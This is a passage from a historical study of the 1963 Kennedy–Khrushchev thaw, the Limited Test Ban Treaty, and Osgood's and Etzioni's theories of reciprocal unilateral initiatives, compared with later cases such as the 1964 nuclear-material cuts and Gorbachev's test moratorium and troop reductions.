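According to Rubenstein's *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry*, the government newspaper *Izvestia*, with a reported circulation of more than 4.5 million, printed Kennedy's speech two days after he gave it, including the passages that criticised communism. Muscovites who talked about it with foreigners were guarded but appreciative. They could not speak freely, so their reaction is weaker evidence than the decision to print the speech. Kennedy had also said that Americans did not need to jam foreign broadcasts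 out of fear for their faith. Soviet jammers let most of the Voice of America's Russian broadcast of the speech through, and within days Moscow stopped jamming the station.

Khrushchev made his announcement about bombers five days after the speech. It was the only early Soviet step that dealt with weapons, but he offered no way to verify it. The Soviet Union already relied more on missiles than on bombers, so the step, like Kennedy's pledge, was a small sacrifice.

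The vote on Yemen is harder to classify. A civil war there had drawn in Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, planned to send observers to a demilitarised zone on the Saudi frontier. Two days before Kennedy spoke, the Soviet Union demanded that the Security Council review the plan. *Russian Proposals On Peace-Keeping*, a newspaper report from that week, said that the Soviet demands were considered certain to be rejected, and that Western sources hoped Moscow would not press them so far as to wreck the mission. On 11 June the Council approved the observers ten to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. TIME's *Yemen* reported that the mission's commander had spent ten days in Beirut waiting for his orders.

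The Soviet decision to drop its objection to the UN observer mission in Yemen may not have been a response to Kennedy's speech the day before. The Soviets had complained that only the Security Council may decide on peacekeeping, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* explained, and they gave up their objection after the Council did decide. One day is also very little time for a government to react to a speech by changing its instructions to its delegates.

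The proposal for a hot line, a teleprinter link for use in a crisis, also predated Kennedy's speech. Horowitz noted that the United States had urged it first, and Kennedy referred to it in the speech as already proposed. Moscow had accepted the idea in principle in April, so although the agreement came only ten days after the speech, the speech can at most have hastened it.

The test ban began as a Soviet proposal, Horowitz also noted, and the talks announced in June came out of diplomacy already under way. They opened on 15 July, and ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy had wanted a comprehensive ban, but the two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so these remained legal. Some critics thought this made the treaty much less of an achievement. Clinton St. Quarterly printed the judgement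 that the two sides could sign the treaty only because it had "a hole in it", and that it ultimately made testing legitimate.

The *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record of American diplomacy reports that Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman on 26 July that Kennedy's June speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt". The negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, which gave him reason to be gracious. He also asked for more, saying that the positions in the speech should be made "even stronger".

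The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed, and the treaty came into force on 10 October (Waging Nonviolence, 2013). During the summer, restraint on atmospheric testing had depended on each government watching what the other did. After four months, the treaty replaced that arrangement with a legal obligation.

On 9 October 1963, after a bad harvest led the Soviet Union to seek grain abroad, Kennedy allowed private American dealers to sell it about $250 million worth of wheat. The sale pleased farmers and earned money, so it was a concession mainly because some Americans did not want to feed a communist rival. In space, the United States had said in September 1962 that it had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly on 19 September 1963 that his government was ready for an agreement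 to ban such weapons from orbit, and a month later the Assembly called on all states to refrain from putting them there. Both superpowers gave up something that neither was doing, and no inspection followed. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US government's arms control agency, counted this understanding among the period's limited agreements, with the hot line and the test ban.

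The two unanswered proposals in the table would have required different concessions. On 20 September, Kennedy suggested to the General Assembly that Americans and Soviets go to the moon together, which would have required each country to open its rocket programme to the other. Moscow did not take up the idea. Khrushchev proposed a pact in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact promised not to attack each other, alongside other ideas that included a freeze on military budgets and observation posts to warn of surprise attack. The pact contained no weapons cuts, but West Germany feared that signing it would amount to recognising East Germany. The Americans promised to consult their allies, but no agreement followed.

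### Etzioni's argument

In *The Kennedy Experiment*, first published in the Western Political Quarterly in 1967, Amitai Etzioni (1970) called these months a partial test of a psychological theory of international relations. The theory holds that when a nation makes conciliatory gestures, others reciprocate and tension falls, and that lower tension makes conflict and war less likely.

Etzioni matched the events to the theory in order. The American University speech provided the context, because a rival can read any single measure in several ways unless told what it is meant to convey. The pledge on tests was the first unilateral initiative. The Soviets replied by publishing the speech, easing their jamming and announcing the halt to bomber production. Etzioni also paired the Soviet vote on Yemen with the American change of position on Hungary. Months of restraint on testing, without any agreement,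 then led to negotiations and a treaty. His own strategy of gradualism prescribed this order, with symbolic gestures first and bargaining later.

Etzioni acknowledged that the gestures had little military value. The United States had recently completed a large series of tests and needed time to analyse the results, so he regarded the pledge as a psychological step. This helped his theory, because if a gesture that gives up almost no military strength is followed by a real thaw, a change in beliefs is the more likely explanation. But the gestures' low military value also makes it easier to argue that neither side had conceded anything and that both would have behaved much the same without the speech.

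Etzioni cited the Soviet replies and the change in the Western public mood as signs that tension had fallen. By autumn the public mood had become a problem for the administration. In the passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, he wrote that officials felt it was "getting out of hand", with people expecting more agreements than the government meant to make.

Strickland (1968), in *Content Analysis*, gives some idea of what happened to American opinion. The study examined about 20,000 items of data from *New York Times* editorials and news stories from 1961 to 1963 on the Cuban crisis, Berlin, the test ban and the Vienna summit. Because Kennedy and Khrushchev held office throughout, changes in coverage could not be due to new leaders. The newspaper's view of Soviet intentions and willingness to cooperate improved and worsened with Soviet initiatives, while its view of American willingness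 to cooperate hardly varied.

This coverage is an example of Osgood's mirror images. In Etzioni's account, an American president started the thaw and the Soviets responded, but the leading American newspaper treated its own side's goodwill as constant and credited the Soviets with the change. If officials thought the same way, they would have seen little need for further American initiatives. Strickland, who measured readers' attention by space and position in the paper, also found that attention to conciliation grew more slowly than attention to crises and fell if the conciliation went on for long. A long series of small steps may therefore lose the public's interest just when Osgood expected it to build pressure.

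Strickland's findings are associations in the coverage of a single newspaper, and he published them before he had finished calculating how consistently his coders had scored the articles. He could not show that warmer coverage caused trust among officials. He also found that even in conciliatory periods, the trust in the Soviets expressed in the paper did not depend much on a belief that their intentions were good. He concluded that Americans were trusting in their own strength and that their old distrust of the Soviets remained.

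### Why the process stopped

Etzioni gave three reasons for the loss of momentum, all on the Western side: the runaway public mood, increasingly bitter objections from the allies (above all West Germany), and the approach of the 1964 election. The administration apparently wanted no more accommodations in the year before the election.

Etzioni also saw a difficulty that the theory's critics had missed. They had warned that the Soviets would accept American concessions and give nothing in return, but the Soviets reciprocated and then began making proposals of their own. Washington now had to respond or spoil the new atmosphere, and if it kept responding it "could lose control of the experiment".

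GRIT assumed that the initiator would have to coax a cautious rival into responding, but in the autumn of 1963 the initiator was the one that needed coaxing. Osgood compared his strategy to courtship, in which either side can lead, but he gave rules only for the side that starts. A government that publicly announces a policy of reducing tension gives its rival a way to embarrass it, by proposing something that sounds peaceful but is awkward to accept. The non-aggression pact was such a proposal, since refusing to promise not to attack sounds belligerent and accepting would have offended an ally.

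The three reasons are not equally serious problems for the strategy. An election is a temporary obstacle, and a later president could resume the initiatives. Allied objections are more serious because they come from the structure of the alliance, and they would probably have grown if the steps had moved from nuclear tests and wheat sales to troops in Germany. The public mood is the strangest obstacle, because Osgood relied on public opinion to push governments forward, but in Etzioni's account officials slowed down partly because it was pushing too hard.

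The process may not have stopped. Matthew Bunn of the Belfer Center objected that Etzioni missed the initiatives that continued under President Johnson. Bunn's list of reciprocal steps includes cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in front-line troops in Central Europe. The study by Bloomfield and colleagues also covers the parallel American and Soviet announcements on nuclear material in April 1964. These were larger in military terms than anything in the summer of 1963. They suggest that reciprocal restraint outlasted the burst of publicity, though they came under a different president, when the two governments were coordinating more of their moves in private.

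Etzioni was right to call the episode a partial test. It provides evidence on his first claim, that one side's gestures prompt gestures from the other and lower tension. It provides little evidence on his second, that war becomes less likely, because the two countries had never fought each other and the episode lasted only five and a half months. They also never reached the stage of gradualism in which negotiators freeze and then reduce arsenals. The test ban left both sides' weapons in place and allowed them to develop new ones through underground testing.

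The first claim also has a weakness, because Etzioni chose and paired the events after he knew how they had turned out. Both sides make conciliatory gestures during any thaw, and an observer can arrange these into moves and replies, as the Yemen vote illustrates. Historians have since proposed other reasons for the Soviet interest in a treaty, including the missile crisis and the quarrel with China.

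### The events compared with Osgood's rules

The ten rules of 1983 make it possible to see how much of GRIT the United States actually tried.

| Osgood's rule | American conduct in 1963 |
|---|---|
| Keep enough nuclear force to retaliate, and no more than that | Kept ample force and went on building missiles |
| Keep conventional forces level, and begin where tension is lowest | Reaffirmed the defence of Berlin and began with tests and communications |
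| Scale the risk of each step to the response | Took no riskier military step after the Soviets responded |
| Signal a complete change of policy and control whatever contradicts it | Changed its tone but announced no continuing programme |
| Announce each step in advance as part of the policy | Did so for the test pledge and seldom afterwards |
| Carry out steps on schedule | Kept the pledge but had no schedule |
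| Persist even without a response | Did not need to, because the response came within days |
| Make steps clear and easy to verify | Chose a step that others could monitor from abroad |
| Vary the kind and place of steps | Acted on tests, the United Nations, trade and space |
| Invite a response without specifying it | Made the pledge depend on the same restraint by others |

The rules that protect the initiator were easy to follow, since the United States gave up nothing it needed. Kennedy's initiatives fit least well with the rules that make GRIT a graduated strategy. Osgood wanted the initiator to answer a reply with a larger step, but the United States did not take one. After Khrushchev announced the halt to bomber production, Washington could have stopped building a weapon of its own. The initiatives fit better with the 1962 rule that a rival should not be able to predict a step, at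 least for the speech, which a small circle in the White House prepared without the usual clearance from the departments.

Kennedy's condition on the pledge also fits the theory poorly. Horowitz held that a unilateral initiative is genuine only if no demand for a reciprocal act comes before or after it. The pledge contained no outright demand, but it would lapse if other states tested. It is closer to Schelling's restraint without a treaty, which lasts only while the other side matches it. The Soviets had used roughly the same wording in 1958.

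It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn states that the president was familiar with *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, but gives no source. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bundy was better placed to know what was planned than what the president had read. If he was right, that explains the lack of a schedule and of larger steps. In that case, the episode shows what one conciliatory opening and some improvisation can bring about, but GRIT as Osgood designed it remained untried.

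The 1963 exchange supports Osgood better than the survey of Americans about Arctic bases does. In the survey, people on the weaker side were very reluctant to answer a small step by the stronger one. In 1963 the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range nuclear weapons, and the American step was small, yet Khrushchev answered within a week. He did not need voters' approval, and he could choose answers that required him to give up as little as Kennedy had with the pledge.

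The United States carried on through some provocations, as Osgood advised. On 10 October, the day after Kennedy approved the wheat sale, Soviet troops began holding up an American convoy on the road to Berlin, and they did so again in early November. At the end of October Soviet police arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor visiting Moscow, as a spy, and freed him in mid-November after Kennedy publicly denied the charge. The Americans resisted on the road to Berlin and did not withdraw permission for the wheat sale.

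## Whether the initiatives caused the test ban

Etzioni credited the 1963 thaw largely to Kennedy's speech and his pledge on testing. Documents declassified since then show where the pledge came from, when the governments agreed to talk, and what else was worrying Khrushchev that summer. The speech did not bring about the Moscow talks, but it may have helped change which kind of treaty Khrushchev would accept.

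### Whether Kennedy knew of GRIT

Matthew Bunn's statement that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book comes from a Belfer Center blog post written on the fiftieth anniversary of the speech. He may have heard this from his father, George Bunn, who had been general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Osgood also advised the agency, but only from 1964, after Kennedy's death.

*Farewell to Arms Control*, an article by Mark Sommer and Gordon Feller in Clinton St. Quarterly, reported to the contrary that McGeorge Bundy had only recently heard of GRIT. It paraphrased Bundy without saying when or to whom he had spoken. He was recalling events more than twenty years old and could speak only for himself. Kennedy might have known the book without mentioning it to him, so both reports could be true, though neither rests on a document from 1963.

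The origin of the pledge is better documented. Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* traces it to William Foster, the agency's director, who recommended a moratorium on atmospheric tests to the president in September and December 1962. Foster wanted to reduce radioactive fallout. Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, explored a version limited to 1963, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, accepted it with conditions. The White House then put the idea aside because Khrushchev had proposed new talks, and Kennedy revived it for his speech. Goodby worked on the test ban at Foster's agency and had some reason to give the agency credit, but he cites the letters and memoranda.

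Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had met Khrushchev privately several times since 1962, contributed to the speech's conciliatory tone. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that some of his wording was used in it. Theodore Sorensen, who drafted the speech, recalled a letter in which Cousins argued that a peaceful statement would make new Soviet attacks on American policy sound unconvincing abroad. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) took this as evidence that Kennedy meant the speech partly as propaganda.

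Osgood's ideas could still have reached the White House indirectly, but the events can be explained without them. Whether they influenced Kennedy matters for deciding if 1963 was a deliberate trial of GRIT, but it matters less for explaining the Soviet response, because Khrushchev could react only to what Kennedy said and did.

### Why the moratorium of 1958–61 collapsed

The 1958 moratorium began as a one-year suspension, which Eisenhower offered after the Soviet announcement that March. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva when testing stopped in the autumn.

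The moratorium was a stopgap until the negotiators finished a treaty, which they never did, mainly because they could not agree on how to check for underground tests. In January 1959 American officials announced that such tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than scientists from both sides had concluded the previous summer. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the reversal "will appear to the Soviets as a breach of faith". The Air Force office that produced the new figures had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the figures, but the office's work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

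The commitment not to test also weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to hold off voluntarily. France, which had made no such commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow counted the French bomb as a Western asset. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended any chance of a settlement at that month's Paris summit.

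A halt in testing also disadvantaged the Soviet Union more. Eisenhower's scientists had advised him that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat complained that the Americans had tested more than a hundred weapons and his own country seventy. The American total was closer to two hundred. During the Berlin crisis that summer, the Soviet Union had more to gain from new tests because its weapons were less advanced.

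Kennedy was also moving toward resuming tests. Early in August he told the National Security Council, "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon," though he worried about opinion at the United Nations. The Soviets tested on 1 September, so he did not have to decide whether to go first. He ordered underground tests after their third explosion, and the first was on 15 September.

Schelling had thought the moratorium held because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did so itself. That expectation was accurate, but it did not stop Khrushchev once he wanted new weapons badly enough. In nearly three years neither government had followed the halt with a larger step, so Osgood could fairly say that nobody had tried GRIT. A sceptic could reply that restraint had lasted only until one side had a strong reason to end it.

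### What each side could monitor

Each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad because an explosion in the open air produces radioactive debris, sound waves and electromagnetic signals. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost at once. An underground explosion shows up mainly as a tremor, which can be hard to tell from an earthquake.

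The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that setting off an underground test in a huge cavity could muffle it. In theory, this could reduce the signal of a 100-kiloton bomb by a factor of 200, to that of a half-kiloton bomb. The cavity would have been hard to dig, because a ten-kiloton test needed a volume of about a million cubic metres.

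The American remedy was to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year, enough to check one in five of the larger tremors that nobody could identify. The Soviets offered three. An invented example shows what the numbers meant. Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. They would then catch at least one with these probabilities:

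| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of five secret tests |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 3 | 14% |

By January 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five. The Soviets would not go above three. Two more inspections would have made little difference to the chance of catching a cheat, so the dispute was largely political. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept so few after his negotiators had asked for 20. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he was partly right, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

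Leaving underground tests out of the ban avoided the quarrel over verification. This supports Osgood's rule that steps should be easy to verify, but it also means that the limits of detection explain the treaty's form at least as well as goodwill does.

Even atmospheric tests could be ambiguous. In June 1963, American sensors picked up what might have been an atmospheric explosion in the Soviet Union. On 21 June, according to the State Department's document list *June 1963*, Kennedy told Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, of a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, suggested a public statement, while Macmillan advised silence. Kennedy made none, and the matter passed. A government following strict tit-for-tat might have resumed testing over a false alarm.

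### The talks that Kennedy announced

Khrushchev made the first important offer on testing after the missile crisis. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that, as a gesture, he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately said that many would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and his interpreter supported him.

The talks broke down when the Americans asked for more in January. Khrushchev was furious that Washington had refused what he probably saw as a generous offer, which he had taken a risk with his own military and the Politburo to make. Osgood would have recognised the problem of one side making a difficult concession and the other seeing it as an opening bid.

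Macmillan restarted the process in March 1963 with a letter urging Kennedy to try again at a higher level. After a month of drafting, the two leaders sent Khrushchev a joint proposal for special envoys to go to Moscow. He received it on 24 April and spent most of the meeting complaining. Thompson concluded the same day that Khrushchev would not change his position on the test ban. But he accepted the envoys on 8 May, and on 8 June, two days before Kennedy's speech, he confirmed that they could come on 15 July.

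The speech therefore cannot have caused the talks it announced. The Soviet position when the talks began still needs explaining. The United States and Britain had offered a ban limited largely to atmospheric tests in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. In November 1961 he had proposed such a ban himself, but only with a moratorium on underground tests. On 2 July 1963, in East Berlin, he accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not insist on stopping underground tests. The negotiators could then work from the Western draft of August 1962.

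### The rival explanations

Each explanation of the thaw implies something about when the Soviets should have moved and what they should have offered.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected form of the Soviet replies |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's speech and pledge | Soon after 10 June | Conciliatory acts in several fields |
| Shock of the missile crisis | From the end of October 1962 | Measures against accidental war, and a test ban |
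| Negotiations already under way | In step with letters and meetings | A treaty close to existing drafts |
| Quarrel with China | Around the talks with the Chinese in July | Agreements with the West that Beijing opposed |
| Economic strain | No particular month | Lower military spending, and trade |
| American superiority in missiles | No particular month | Agreements without inspectors |
| Low cost of the pledge | Once both sides had finished testing | Gestures equally cheap to make |

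The missile crisis accounts well for Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 and for Soviet interest in a hot line. Goodby notes that it is generally considered the main reason Khrushchev returned to the test ban. But it does not explain why he then refused to compromise for months, or why he changed his position on underground tests more than eight months after the crisis.

The negotiations explain the treaty's wording and how quickly the diplomats finished it. They cannot explain the Soviet change of position on 2 July, since the same draft had been available for ten months. They also do not explain the halt in bomber production or the end of jamming, which were not on the agenda at Geneva.

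The Soviet quarrel with China fits the date best. Khrushchev spoke three days before a Chinese delegation opened talks in Moscow, and the two sets of negotiations overlapped. Harriman, the American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. During the talks, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the treaty would help to call the Chinese to account when they tested their first bomb. But in March Thompson had expected the same quarrel to leave Khrushchev too preoccupied to take a test ban seriously. The quarrel is a weak explanation on its own if experts could use it to predict either outcome. It also explains the June gestures less well, though any improvement in relations with the West would have given Khrushchev another option.

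Khrushchev's requests are consistent with economic strain. He wanted a freeze on military budgets, and in July he also suggested that both sides reduce their troops in Germany. Roger Hilsman, an official in Kennedy's State Department, argued in his memoirs that the pressures that led the Soviets to put missiles in Cuba later led them to accept the treaty. If he was right, those pressures do not explain why Khrushchev chose confrontation in 1962 and conciliation in 1963. The treaty also allowed him to test only underground, which was more expensive.

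American superiority explains why Khrushchev refused inspectors, but it does not explain well why he accepted the treaty. The treaty allowed underground testing, in which the Americans had more experience. Sorensen wrote that Kennedy did not count on success in Moscow, since a limited ban required the Soviets to accept permanent inferiority. The Soviet Union had also been behind in 1961, and it responded then by resuming its tests.

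The United States gave up little by making the pledge in 1963. Seaborg (1963), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in *Office Diary* that on 21 June, eleven days after the speech, he and other officials spent nearly two hours on the shots proposed for a 1964 atmospheric test series. Decisions recorded on 19 June also covered overseas atmospheric tests. The pledge was conditional, so preparing for its failure did not break it. The small sacrifice explains why the first exchanges were so small, but not why the Soviets replied at all or why Khrushchev made the larger concession over underground testing.

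The timing supports the idea that Kennedy's speech helped bring about the test ban. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban out of hand until late spring, then accepted one 22 days after the speech. Burr and Montford think the speech and the secret letters that preceded it broke the ice, and Khrushchev called the speech "balm". The CIA heard almost immediately from a Soviet official at an international organisation that the speech had improved the prospects for a treaty. But he was not a reliable guide, since he also thought that inspections would be easy to settle and that the Chinese talks could only go well.

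Kennedy's speech and the approaching Chinese talks were new between early May and 2 July, while the missile crisis, Soviet economic problems and American superiority were not. The speech and the talks probably worked together, since a friendlier American president made an agreement with the West easier to defend in Moscow and the coming break with China made it more useful. The CIA's briefing after the treaty listed several motives, including the spread of nuclear weapons, China and relaxed tension in Europe that would allow defence cuts. American documents cannot show how much each motive mattered to Khrushchev.

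### What a single case can show

One example of Soviet reciprocation disproves the critics' claim that it would never happen. But a single example cannot show how often conciliatory steps work, and it is poor evidence that those steps caused the outcome when other causes could also have produced it.

A rough calculation shows how much the other causes matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that steps like Kennedy's can bring about a thaw. If they can, the chance of a thaw in 1963 was perhaps 90 per cent. If they can't, the missile crisis, China and the planned talks might still have made one 60 per cent likely. Seeing the thaw should then raise the person's confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the chance of a thaw without the speech had been 10 per cent, seeing one would have raised that confidence to 90 per cent. The disagreement between Etzioni and his critics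 is therefore mainly about how likely a thaw was anyway.

The Soviet Union had earlier refused nearly the same treaty, which shows that the offer alone was not enough. This is only weak evidence that the speech made the difference, because so much else had changed by 1963. People also remember 1963 because it ended well, while researchers pay less attention to conciliatory speeches that received no answer. A fair test therefore needs cases chosen without regard to how they ended.

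### Underground testing after the treaty

Even if Kennedy's steps did produce the treaty, the treaty did less to slow the arms race than its supporters had hoped. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests until 1993, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion.

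Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told senators that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and so prolong American technological superiority. This argument made the treaty easier to ratify, but it was nearly the opposite of what Osgood wanted an initiator to tell its rival. Total testing rose after 1963. The New York Review of Books essay reported that the laboratories learned to do underground almost everything they had once thought possible only in the air, and used these tests to perfect missile defences and missiles with several warheads.

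The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which was a gain for public health. A 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Scoville (1977) concluded in *Meaningful Arms Control* that the treaty was at best an environmental agreement.

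Stopping the fallout also removed much of the pressure for a wider ban. Parents had worried about radioactive strontium in their children's milk, and few of them felt the same urgency about underground tests. Osgood could have predicted this from his own psychology, since he had argued that people respond more to immediate and concrete things than to remote ones. The day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, Khrushchev reminded Soviet newspaper readers that it did not end the arms race and called for further steps. Apart from the parallel cuts in nuclear material in 1964, few followed before his colleagues removed him from office that October.

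## Other unilateral initiatives between states

The thaw of 1963 is well remembered partly because it ended in a treaty. Governments have taken other unilateral steps, and rivals matched some within days and ignored others. Five cases between 1964 and 2022 had very different outcomes.

| Date | Initiator | Step | How others could check it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1964 | United States | Less plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | No inspection | Soviet cuts, announced the same day |
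| August 1985 | Soviet Union | Halt to all nuclear tests | Seismic stations | The United States went on testing |
| December 1988 | Soviet Union | 500,000 fewer troops | Satellites and observers | An American proposal nearly six months later |
| September 1991 | United States | Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons | No inspection | Soviet withdrawals, announced eight days later |
| April 2022 | United States | No destructive missile tests against satellites | Radar tracking of debris | Allies joined, but Russia and China did not |

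### The cutbacks of 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the United States would make a quarter less enriched uranium and close four of the reactors that produced plutonium, the other main nuclear explosive. He did not make the cuts depend on a Soviet answer, but his officials soon looked for one in private. They considered asking to inspect closed Soviet plants, since Johnson had already offered to let one American reactor be inspected. The Soviet reply in March did not address inspection. According to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Soviet ambassador said his government's traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament".

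On 20 April Johnson announced a further cut in enriched uranium production. Together with the earlier cuts, it would reduce output of enriched uranium by 40 per cent and of plutonium by 20 per cent over four years. The same day, Moscow announced that it would stop building two large plutonium reactors and make less uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, but it did not say how much less. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev explained that he would base the amount on the output of all the NATO countries, and that he knew nothing of France's plans.

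In the same message Khrushchev called the step useful but limited, and denied that it was disarmament. He cared more about the method, in which the two governments had acted "as a matter of mutual example", first on military budgets and now on nuclear material. He wanted to apply it elsewhere, and offered to reduce Soviet troops in East Germany if the Americans reduced the troops they kept permanently in West Germany and the West German army did not grow to fill the gap. As in the autumn of 1963, the United States had begun the exchange and now had to answer a Soviet proposal that would alarm its most important ally on the continent.

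The troop proposal did not become a matching programme, but the budget restraint lasted a little longer. In January 1965 Johnson told Khrushchev's successor, in *Message From President Johnson to Chairman Kosygin*, that both governments had stopped the annual rise in military spending without a formal agreement. He admitted that the reductions might be small. American spending rose again that year with the war in Vietnam. Johnson had hinted at this in the April speech, when he also told his audience about new orders to strengthen South Vietnam's forces, according to a press account reposted in Realtime1960s' *LBJ addresses AP luncheon in New York*. Osgood had warned against mixing conciliatory and threatening messages in this way.

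The United States gave up little by making the cuts because it had a large lead. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) describes how Eisenhower proposed a complete, inspected halt in 1960, over the objections of his defence secretary. Eisenhower thought a halt would preserve the American advantage and give inspectors access throughout the Soviet Union. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his country should agree when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. The vague cuts of 1964 avoided this objection because each side chose its own amount, which also meant that they restricted neither side much.

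Reconstructed Soviet production records allow a rough check. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates Soviet enrichment up to the end of 1987 at about 400 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Centrifuges, which the Soviet Union began to introduce in 1964, did about 70 per cent of this, or 280 million units. Fuel for power stations, ships and research reactors accounted for about 136 million units. Even if the Soviet Union did all of that civilian and naval work from 1964 onwards, at least 144 million units from those years remained for weapon-grade uranium, more than half of all the work that Podvig estimates was available for it up to the end of 1987.

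Khrushchev may still have kept his word, because he promised only to make less than planned, and a long-run total cannot show whether production dipped for a few years. But the Soviet Union made highly enriched uranium for weapons until 1988, whereas the United States stopped doing so in 1964. The promise about plutonium fits the record better. Podvig dates the construction of the last Soviet graphite reactors for plutonium to 1965, although the programme may have been near its end anyway.

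Other governments judged the cuts mainly by what they implied about alliances. The British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, told Parliament that the announcements would help to build confidence (Hansard, 1964). According to the State Department's account of an American meeting two days after Johnson's speech, India approved and France found the action rather unsatisfactory. China maintained that the Americans had deceived the Soviets, and that Washington was siding with Khrushchev in his quarrel with Beijing.

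### The test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. It lasted almost nineteen months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the United States carried out more than twenty tests in that time.

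The Reagan administration held that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and that the Soviets could stop without disadvantage because they had just finished a busy series of tests. Eisenhower (1958) had already raised the second objection in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, calling it "peculiar" that Moscow announced a halt immediately after testing with unprecedented intensity.

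Kennedy's 1963 pledge also followed a series of tests, so timing alone cannot explain why it was reciprocated and the Soviet halt of 1985 was not. The difference was what the other side would have had to give up. In 1963 both superpowers could keep testing underground, but matching the 1985 halt would have ended all American testing while US laboratories were developing new warheads and studying a nuclear-powered laser for missile defence.

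The moratorium was a hard test of Osgood's rule on persistence, but Gorbachev departed from other parts of the strategy. He repeated one step instead of varying the steps, and he attached deadlines, so each extension looked like a new demand. He also asked for one specific reply, while under Osgood's rules the United States could have reciprocated in another way, such as by cutting missiles.

The Soviet halt did draw responses from Americans outside the administration. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitoring on their territory for decades. That August the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for most American tests, but it backed down in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.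 Osgood had expected public opinion to press a reluctant government into responding. In this case it came fairly close but failed, even in a democracy with an organised movement against nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev had more success with his next attempt, a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing that he announced in October 1991. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on the United States. By then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union no longer existed, so this success is not evidence that the first Soviet moratorium had a delayed effect.

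### The troop cuts of 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without waiting for negotiations. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It would cut its forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union by a total of 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

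These cuts were better evidence of peaceful intentions than the test moratorium. Western governments had feared a surprise attack by Soviet armoured divisions since the 1950s, and a state planning one was unlikely to disband the units it needed. NATO could also watch the units leave. The Soviet Union still had more tanks than NATO, so the cuts stayed within the margin of security that Osgood required.

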